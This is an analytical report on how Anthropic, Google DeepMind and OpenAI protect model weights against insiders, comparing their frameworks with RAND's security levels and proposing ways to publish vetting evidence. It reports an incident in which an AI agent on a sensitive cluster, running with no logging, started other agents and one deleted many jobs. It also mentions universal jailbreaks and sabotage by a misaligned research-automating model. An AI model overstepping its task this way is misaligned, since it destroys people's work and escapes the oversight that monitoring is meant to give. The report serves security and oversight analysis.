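A company could limit the cost of vetting by restricting access to a few ideas that are easy to steal and likely to stay valuable for years. If 60 people needed to know them, deep vetting for those 60 and the 50 custodians would cost $686,400 at the government's price. The other researchers could still talk to each other about everything else.

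## What AI companies have committed to on insiders

Most public information about how frontier developers plan to handle insiders comes from their safety frameworks. These are the companies' own policies on which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and how they protect models that have them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish one, but none of the three commits in its framework to clearance-like vetting or to a schedule for rescreening staff.

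| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
| RAND level named | SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | None |
| Insiders | Current protections leave out people who can get access to systems that process the weights | By RAND's definitions, outside SL2 and inside SL3 and SL4 | Malicious insiders included, in general terms |
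| Staff screening | No promise | No rules of its own | No set checks or schedule |

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. Its framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and recommends a RAND level for each. It recommends security "generally aligned" with SL2 for a model that could significantly help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others on a large scale. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

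SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so Google's recommendations call for no specific protection against a dishonest engineer for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the model also speeds up AI research. At SL4, RAND's benchmarks would add a personnel reliability program like the one for nuclear weapons. But Google describes its levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's, so it could use other measures. Google also presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, since protecting one company's weights does little good if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another.

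OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI wants its safeguards to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. This goal is broader than Anthropic's current scope because it excludes no group of insiders, but it is too vague to test because OpenAI doesn't specify how capable an insider the safeguards should stop.

The firmest promise of staff screening is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies signed in 2025. The Code requires signatories to protect against insider threats, and its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unencrypted weights. These checks resemble the one at RAND's SL3, but SL3 also includes screening every six months. State laws in California and New York require less. Frontier developers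 must publish a safety plan and follow it, but, as Delaney and colleagues point out, the laws set no minimum standard for the plan.

### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3, its stronger set of protections (policy update log, Anthropic 2026). The plans included several internal clearance levels, an insider threat program, temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, and fake weights to trap thieves. They did not mention background checks. At the time, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

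On May 14, 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with no skill at hacking or deception therefore counts as sophisticated if they can request temporary access. ASL-3 still covers attempts to steal the weights by an accountant with neither kind of access, but it leaves out most of the people whom RAND wants companies to screen every six months. Another passage in the report mentions only persistent access, so it is unclear whether ASL-3 covers an unskilled employee who can only request temporary access.

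The similar names ASL-3 and SL3 are misleading, because a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3. Both are meant to stop criminal groups, but SL3 is also meant to stop insiders with significant access, while ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can get at the weights.

### The reasons and the criticism

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the 2025 exclusion in its changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that the relatively few employees able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For models that automate AI research, it expected the main danger to be sabotage by the model, which requires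 no theft.

The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable if the employee works for a foreign state, which would probably keep the weights to itself. It is weaker if the employee posts them online, because Anthropic can try to fix a jailbreak but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

The small number of employees is not very reassuring either, because a single person could steal the weights. If 200 people had the opportunity and each had a 0.1 percent chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18 percent. The 200 and the 0.1 percent are invented, and the calculation assumes that employees act independently and that every attempt succeeds.

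Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, complained that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements just before it had to meet them. Others argued that the exclusion applied to hundreds of people with the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, including some who didn't work for Anthropic.

Anthropic's explanation has since changed. In 2025 it considered protection against these insiders unwarranted for the models it had at the time. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that such protection "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is more candid about the company's limits and gives outsiders more reason to ask when it will make those investments.

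### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Under the old version, it had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Version 3.4, still the latest listed on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

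RAND's scale appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the latter, it adds that even malicious employees with the most access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It would use compartments, technical controls and monitoring to restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation doesn't mention vetting, which would be poorly suited to controlling a chief executive because the security team works for that person.

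The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the language on insiders and SL4 but was surprised that Anthropic would not try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. That criticism is fair, although the policy makes the recommendations binding in one situation. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety along the lines of its recommendations. It also promises to match its competitors' overall level of protection if all of them have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor.

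Anthropic's plan for insiders relies on monitoring. The company wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by both people and models.

Anthropic's monitoring still had gaps in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An employee planning a theft would look for the same kind of gap.

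Contractors are another weak point. The same report disclosed that about 50,000 people working for outside data-labeling companies had used Anthropic's models after being vetted only by those companies. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few such contractors had exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the discovery began with an outside tip and that the flaw had been open for several weeks. The contractors did not get the weights, but stricter vetting of Anthropic's own employees would not have prevented their access to the models.

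### Where the companies stand

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale to set targets, and Anthropic has adopted some of the measures on RAND's lists. None of the three companies claims in its framework to have reached a RAND level.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights. Some, such as two-person approval, are also on RAND's lists, but none of the ten involves vetting staff. The report also groups possible attacks into six categories, such as break-ins, compromised suppliers and stolen data, but none is the recruitment of an employee. Anthropic probably checks its staff, since it says it has tried to align its security with ISO 27001, an international standard that includes screening job candidates. But a company can follow the standard with a fairly basic check.

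Estimates of how secure the companies are rest on very different evidence, and one comes from Anthropic itself.

| Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | No company meets SL3 | One sentence in an academic paper, without evidence |
| May 2025 | Most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; some are much lower | Thiergart's personal impression |
| August 2026 | No frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers | Anthropic's own risk report |
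| December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Press reports citing security reviews and unnamed sources |

The first estimate comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which appeared online in July 2025 but is dated September 2024. It therefore can't count as evidence about the companies' security in mid-2025.

Thiergart, who knew the companies well through the SL5 Task Force, thought a few might already be starting on parts of SL4, but warned that none of this had been stated publicly. The December 2026 reports are the best evidence of the four because they are based on security reviews, but the public can't read those reviews.

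Together, the estimates suggest that the leading companies were close to SL3 by late 2026 and well short of SL4. They contain almost no information about vetting. A reviewer who concentrated on hackers might judge a company with excellent network security to be close to SL3 even if its background checks were superficial.

Published outside reviews have not filled this gap. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. The review assessed the risk from misaligned models, so it doesn't confirm how well Anthropic protects its weights or checks its staff.

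Anthropic's policy automatically requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic briefs on these reports, can also request a review of all or part of any report, but that review may stay private. Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who are experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities. It can divide a report among several reviewers, so it could give the security sections to someone who knows about espionage, but it hasn't promised to. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't judge how well they worked.

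### Publishing evidence without helping spies

Delaney and colleagues propose a list of evidence on insiders that companies could report. It includes a summary of background checks for high-risk roles, the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, violations of security rules, and the number of people flagged for concerning behavior. They would put this evidence in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious insider could exploit details of the vetting.

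A company could publish more about its personnel screening without much danger. It could announce, for example, that 170 people can get access to its weights, that all of them have passed an identity check, a criminal record search, a credit check and an interview, and that 165 have been rescreened on time. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from this that it couldn't guess. The company should keep secret its interview questions, the debts or contacts that lead to rejection, and the behavior that sets off an alert. It should also leave out names and job titles, which would give foreign recruiters a list of targets.

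The number of people flagged is harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence of safety when the vetting is thorough. Without thorough vetting, a low number means little, since a company that checked nobody would also report zero. Publishing the number could also reveal who was flagged. If a company reported one flag among the 20 people who may copy the weights, coworkers could probably work out who had lost access that month. A single annual figure for the whole company would reduce this risk.

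An outside auditor could check the claims without publishing any personal details. If a tenth of the 170 files lacked a required check, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such file about 89 percent of the time. The auditor could then publish the result in a sentence. The employees would have to accept that another outsider might read about their debts, so the auditor would need careful vetting too.

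Complete screening files show only that the company did the checks. To find out whether the checks work, the company could hire testers to apply for sensitive jobs with invented histories, and publish how many its screening caught. Trained spies would be harder to catch than most testers, so the company should expect its screening to catch a smaller share of them.
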